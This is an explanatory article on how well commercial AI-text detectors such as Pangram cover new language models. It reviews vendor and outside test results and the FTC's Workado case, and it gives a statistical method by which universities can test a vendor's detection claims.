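Pangram's model card for version 3.3 has a similar limitation. Masrour and colleagues report that the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 academic texts, 0.23% of 41,940 pieces of creative writing, and 1.5% of 2,536 texts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from many models. They claim better detection of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 but give no miss rate for either.

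The card separates tests on familiar datasets from tests on sources and subjects that the company kept out of training. It doesn't mention a test on a language model whose text was kept out of training. The company's launch-day posts come closer to such a test, but they cover only the releases it chose to write about.

Pangram published more detail with version 4 in July 2026. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) summarises the company's figures. Kharisma works for eesel, which sells an AI blog-writing tool and runs its own drafts through Pangram before publishing them. Pangram tested version 4 on 519,993 English texts from 26 models, or about 20,000 per model if it used equal numbers. Version 4 missed 0.34% of them, compared with 1.99% for version 3.

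Unlike the earlier card, this one gives a miss rate for each model, so a high rate for one model would not be hidden in an average. In Pangram's test, the rates ranged from 0.130% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605% for xAI's Grok 4.3.

The same table shows that the previous version, Pangram 3.3.2, missed 5.1% of text from the Gemini family, compared with 0.5% for version 4. The May model card gave no results by model, so readers could not have learned of this weakness from it. In June, Epoch AI found that Pangram 3.3.2 missed more of Gemini's style imitations than of Claude's or GPT's. The company's own figures later showed the same weakness in its internal test, although it was much smaller there.

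According to Kharisma, Pangram found no meaningful relation between a model's release date and how well version 4 detected it. Nakajima and Mizuno had found no significant relation for version 3.3.2 either. But by July, Pangram had had time to collect text from all but the newest of the 26 models, so low miss rates on the older ones don't show how well the detector did in the weeks after each was released. Ren and colleagues found that it missed text from GPT-5.4 in the weeks after that model came out.

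### Outside tests of version 4

When Kharisma wrote in August 2026, nobody outside the company had published a test of Pangram 4. Two studies in October tested it on quite different texts. Desai and colleagues also tested version 4.1.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used Pangram 4 to check the results of an open detector. Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected almost no AI text. That is consistent with an underlying false positive rate of about 0.001% to 0.036%, a range that includes the 0.0041% the company advertises.

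Pangram did worse in the same study on text in other languages, missing 29.2% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark. Kharisma reports that the company's own figures show a miss rate of 1.24% across 18 languages, with a high of 5.3% for Urdu. As with GPT-5.4, the outside test gave a much higher miss rate than the company's own, though the difference could come from the languages, the models or the kinds of text.

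*SnapJudge* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival detector, tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs. Pangram's own labels caught 32.4% of the machine-written proofs in text extracted from PDF files. When the researchers loosened its threshold to allow a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught an average of 65.6% or 87.1% across the leading model families, depending on the form of input. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the strict default threshold and from how the software extracts formulas.

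According to Kharisma, Pangram's model card had warned customers that writing dominated by mathematical notation is outside the detector's main scope or more prone to error. The test shows that the warning is justified, but it is little evidence of whether Pangram covers a particular model. A mathematics journal would still need to know about the problem, whichever models its authors use.

The price of commercial detectors makes broad outside tests difficult. Kharisma reports that Pangram charges $500 per million words for version 4 through its API, ten times the price of version 3. At that rate, a benchmark with 1,000 texts of 500 words from each of 26 models would cost $6,500. Kharisma also cites a research group in Darmstadt that left commercial detectors out of a benchmark because testing them would have cost more than $1,500. The web study ran Pangram on only a sample of its pages to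 limit the cost.

Companies can remove this obstacle by donating credits, as Pangram did for Ren and colleagues. Researchers then depend on the company whose product they are testing, although Pangram's donation didn't prevent an unfavourable result. Cost is much less of a barrier to checking one new model, since 100 texts of 500 words would cost $25 at the same rate.

### Lists of supported models

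Most customers will see a list of AI brands before a technical report. On an older version of its homepage, Pangram promised to detect writing from "ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and more", without naming any model versions.

A list like this doesn't show which models the detector covers. ChatGPT and Claude have each run on many model versions, and Perplexity is a search product that offers models from several companies. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on GPT-4 that missed nearly all of GPT-5.4's rewrites, yet a list for such a detector could truthfully include "GPT".

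"And more" is an even weaker claim, because customers can't check which models it covers. A more useful list would name each version, the date of the test, the kind of text, the detection rate and the false positive rate. Napier's three rows for GPT-5 come closer to this than Pangram's homepage did, although they omit the number of texts and don't break down the results by subject.

A detector can also do badly on a type of document that its customers commonly check. Kharisma describes a study at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that tested four detectors on 160 academic papers of at least 4,000 words. Turnitin missed every paper written entirely by AI, while Pangram's results were the closest to the truth. Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram didn't flag any of the human-written papers as AI. A university couldn't have predicted the difference between Turnitin and Pangram from the lists of AI brands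 that each company says its product detects.

### The Workado case

Advertising a detector's accuracy without good evidence can also have legal consequences. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Workado for advertising its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate.

According to the FTC, Workado told customers it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work only on academic text. In independent testing, the detector was 53% accurate on general text, which is hardly better than guessing if half the texts are human-written.

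Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order, which the FTC made final in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

Workado's advertisement allegedly applied an accuracy figure to text that its detector wasn't built to classify. Many claims about new models have a similar problem, although the alleged gap in this case concerned the type of text rather than the language model that wrote it.

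## How to check a claim that a detector covers a model

A university that has only a vendor's list of AI brands or a single accuracy figure can restate the vendor's claim as one that a test could disprove, then look for an outside test of that claim. If it finds none, it can run its own test with about 150 texts per model.

### Making the claim testable

A vendor's promise to detect "ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and more" is too vague to test. A history department could test, for example, the claim that version 4.1 of the detector, at its default setting, flags at least 95% of the 1,000-word essays that Claude Opus 5.5 writes from an essay question, and at most 1% of essays by the department's own students.

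In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram objects to the 0.2% false positive rate that Copyleaks, a competing vendor, gives on its website, because customers can't tell which texts were used to measure it. Jabarian and Imas write that published accuracy claims often rely on private data and a single threshold.

The restated claim needs to name an exact model version. Some model names are aliases, which point to a new version whenever the developer updates the model. Nakajima and Mizuno excluded aliases and used only fixed identifiers, so anyone could tell which model wrote each text.

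Checking the claim also requires a definition of AI text. A department might want to catch only essays that a model wrote from start to finish, or also essays that a student drafted and a model polished. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends evaluating detectors for one intended use and reports that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some definitions of AI text.

Acceptable error rates depend on what happens to people whose work is flagged. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector on every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review, which implies about 970 submissions. If people had written all of them, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about ten. Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing the highest tolerable false positive rate before comparing detectors.

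The university should also ask whether the vendor trained the detector on text from the model in question, because a good result on a model used in training is weak evidence of how well the detector will do on the next release.

### Looking for an outside test that matches

You can check the claim against a published test if the test used the same detector version, model version and kind of text. Most tests differ in at least one of these, and some differences matter more than others.

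| How the published test differs | Why the result may not carry over |
|---|---|
| Older detector version | The vendor may have retrained it or changed how it turns scores into verdicts |
| Older version of the same model | A new generation can write very differently, as GPT-5 did |
| Text written from a plain prompt, when users submit rewritten drafts | Detectors miss far more rewrites |
| Different subject, language or length | Miss rates and false positive rates can both change |
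| Threshold tuned on the test texts | Customers have no labelled texts to tune it on |
| Results pooled over several models | One badly covered model can disappear in the average |
| Different rule for "mixed" verdicts | The same verdicts can give quite different miss rates |

Tuned thresholds are easy to overlook. *READER* (2026), which introduces a new detector, tested 15 older ones at the thresholds that made them most accurate on its test texts, to show the best they could do. Most did worse when one threshold was used for every kind of text. RAID's leaderboard sets a separate threshold for each kind of text, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) explains. For its other tests, *DeBERTa-ConPara* fixes one threshold in advance, because retuning can hide a detector's failures on particular generators.

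The most useful published tests change one thing at a time, so a reader can see which change made a detector do badly. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with text from nine models on five subjects, tests detectors separately on unseen generators, new subjects and more complex prompts.

There doesn't seem to be an established standard for reporting detector tests. The closest American effort comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose pilot study (NIST, 2025) had detectors judge human- and machine-written summaries of news articles. It scored them partly by AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a detector's stated probability and the correct answer (1 for AI text, 0 for human text). Neither measure gives the miss rate at a product's default setting. NIST's 2026 text challenge has a wider purpose, since its detectors also estimate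 how many readers will believe a text.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, distinguishes a technique's effectiveness, which is how well it separates AI text from human text, from its reliability, which includes how consistently it works across purposes and subjects. The Commission has also approved a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. But the code mainly concerns marks that AI companies add to their own output, such as watermarks, while commercial detectors mostly judge text without them.

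### Collecting human texts

A university that runs its own test should use human writing from before ChatGPT's release, of the same kind it plans to check. Archived essays or other submissions are ideal if privacy rules allow the university to upload them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* similarly uses web pages from before 2022 as the human texts for its check.

The tester has to check the dates and look at the texts. Epoch AI took its human passages from web pages archived before 2022 and from the source files of scientific papers, then compared each passage with its source word by word. Nakajima and Mizuno found that 1,957 of the 37,307 database records they had selected contained a standard description of the journal instead of an abstract. If they had kept those records, they would have counted them as human texts that the detector cleared.

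Old writing becomes less representative of current human writing every year as people's subjects and vocabulary change, so a detector might flag recent human writing more often than writing from 2015. Ren and colleagues trained a word-frequency method on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020. It estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences, although the true share was presumably close to zero.

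Recent writing that is certainly human is expensive to collect, because someone has to pay writers and make sure they don't use a model. A university can get it more cheaply from supervised exams, although exam answers are usually shorter and rougher than coursework. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the false positive rate from old coursework and use a smaller batch of recent supervised writing to check for a large change.

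### Generating the AI texts

For each human text, the tester can use the same prompt to ask every model for a matching text of about the same length. If users are likely to submit edited drafts, the test also needs a separate batch of human texts rewritten by the models. Several prompts are better than one, because 150 essays from a single prompt mostly show how the detector performs on that prompt.

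The models tested should be the ones people in that setting use, plus a few less common ones, such as Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Grok, because published audits of commercial products have mostly left those out.

The test passages need some cleaning. Nakajima and Mizuno discarded 47 of 92,000 rewrites that were empty or cut off, and removed phrases such as "Here is a rewritten version" from another 349. A student would delete such a phrase before handing in the essay, so leaving it in would make the text too easy to detect. Epoch AI removed titles and headings for a similar reason. GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI trimmed its passages, then cut the last sentences of other passages so that the endings would match. Curly quotation marks and long dashes should usually stay, because most users would leave them in.

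AI companies' terms of use can limit the choice of models, as Anthropic's requirements did in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on the models' output, which is a different use from running a finished detector on a few hundred essays. A tester should still read the terms before starting. If a model is open-weight, the tester can download a fixed copy and keep it, subject to its licence.

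### Running the detector and recording the results

The test should use the vendor's default threshold and the same route that staff will use (website, API or plug-in), because different routes can give different verdicts. Running a few texts through both the website and the API can also help catch mistakes in reading the API output. GPTZero says that Jabarian and Imas read the wrong field in its output.

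The tester should decide how to count "mixed" and "AI-assisted" verdicts before seeing any results. The tester should also record the test date, the detector version, each model's identifier and settings, the prompts, and the detector's score and label for every text. The results should give the number of misses and the number of texts for each model and each task, because a reader can calculate the uncertainty from "3 of 150 missed" but not from "98% detected".

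### How many texts are enough

If a detector misses a share $p$ of a model's texts, the chance that it misses none of $n$ texts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector catches every text in a test, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3.0% for 99 texts, the number per model in Epoch AI's test, and 13.9% for 20 texts. A perfect score on 20 essays is therefore weak support for a claim of 99% detection.

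When the detector does miss some texts, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With $\hat p$ for the observed miss rate and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini, which gives a range of 32.5% to 64.8% for its miss rate. That range is wide, but even the lower end would be unacceptable to most journals. Pangram also missed 319 of 400 rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, which gives a much narrower range of 76% to 83%.

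Telling a 1% miss rate from a 5% one takes more texts than finding a large failure. The tester can set a limit on the number of misses, so that a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass less than 5% of the time. Several combinations of sample size and limit achieve this:

| Texts from the model | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
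|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 93% |

With 59 texts, the test is strict enough to reject the 5% detector, but it would also reject the 1% detector almost half the time. With 153 texts, it usually rejects the 5% detector and passes the 1% detector. At 500 words each, 153 texts total 76,500 words per model, which would cost about $38 at the price reported for Pangram 4.

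It is harder to show that a detector misses more of one model's texts than another's, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 1% and 5%, the tester would need nearly 300 texts from each model.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives, but the rates are lower, so the test needs more texts. Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes 299 human texts with no flags, and a claim of less than 0.01% takes about 30,000. Pangram flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.0005% to 0.11% for its false positive rate. Few universities could check the lowest rates that vendors advertise. But the human texts need testing only once for each detector version, however many models the test covers.

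These calculations treat each text as independent, which overstates the evidence if several come from the same person. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but only 99 authors wrote them, five passages each. If the passages are independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.6%. If a detector always gave the same verdict on all five passages by an author, there would be only 99 independent observations, and the bound would be 3%. The correct bound is probably between the two, so 300 essays by 300 students are better evidence than five essays from each of 60 students.

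The intervals also account only for random variation among texts like those in the test. They don't account for differences in prompt or subject, which may be why Pangram's two published results on GPT-5.4 were so far apart.

### Why the worst of many models looks worse than it is

Suppose a university tests 20 models with 100 texts each, and the detector's true miss rate is 5% for all of them. By chance alone, the model with the most misses would have a measured miss rate of about 9% on average, and the one with the fewest about 1%. The university could then conclude that the detector is weak on one model and almost perfect on another, although the models are equally easy to detect.

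Ordinary 95% intervals don't prevent this mistake. Each has about a 5% chance of leaving out the true rate, so with 20 independent intervals, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each model. If the tester had planned to examine only one model, ten misses in 100 texts would be reasonable evidence that the detector's miss rate for that model is above 5%, since a true rate of 5% would produce ten or more misses less than 3% of the time. For the worst of 20 models, the usual correction divides the 5% error allowance by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each model, so the tester would need 13 misses.

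Retesting the suspicious model on new texts is often better. The tester should calculate the second result from the new texts alone, because the model was singled out for its result on the first batch. If the true rate is 5%, the second result will probably be close to 5%. A large failure will still be clear after either remedy. Muse-Glimmer had the highest miss rate of the 23 versions that Nakajima and Mizuno submitted to Pangram, but with 400 texts, chance can't explain a miss rate of 80% when the typical rate is about a third.

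If a vendor tests its detector on many models and advertises the highest detection rate, that rate will usually be too high, even if the vendor measured every rate honestly.

### When to repeat the test

Nakajima and Mizuno argue that whether a detector still applies depends more on which model versions have appeared since its last check than on how much time has passed. A yearly retest could therefore come months too late or find nothing new. Most new versions in their study caused little trouble, so a full test after each release would waste effort.

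A small check can show when a full test is necessary. The tester generates 20 texts with the new model and runs a full test if the detector misses two or more. If the detector's true miss rate is 1%, this check leads to an unnecessary full test about 2% of the time. If the rate has jumped to 30%, the check misses the problem less than 1% of the time. It would usually miss a smaller rise, to 5%, so a new generation of a widely used model warrants a full test whatever the small check shows. A large change in vocabulary is another reason to run a full test.

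A detector update calls for a broader retest because it can change every error rate. The tester should rerun the human texts and texts from older models, since an update can reduce coverage of those models.

Reusing the original test texts makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can look only at the verdicts that changed. Suppose that, after an update, a detector misses eight of 150 texts that it used to catch and catches one that it used to miss. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the update probably did some harm. But the vendor may have kept the submitted texts and trained the detector on them. Each retest therefore also needs some new texts, and a much higher detection rate on the old texts would suggest that the detector was trained on them.

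Sometimes a retest isn't possible. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it, and Epoch AI warns that vendors can update detectors without notice. In its contract, a university can ask for notice of updates and access to the old version long enough to compare it with the new one.

Jabarian and Imas call for routine public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Without such audits, several universities could share the work by testing different models and publishing their counts. To compare results, they would need to use the same prompts, detector version and rule for mixed verdicts.
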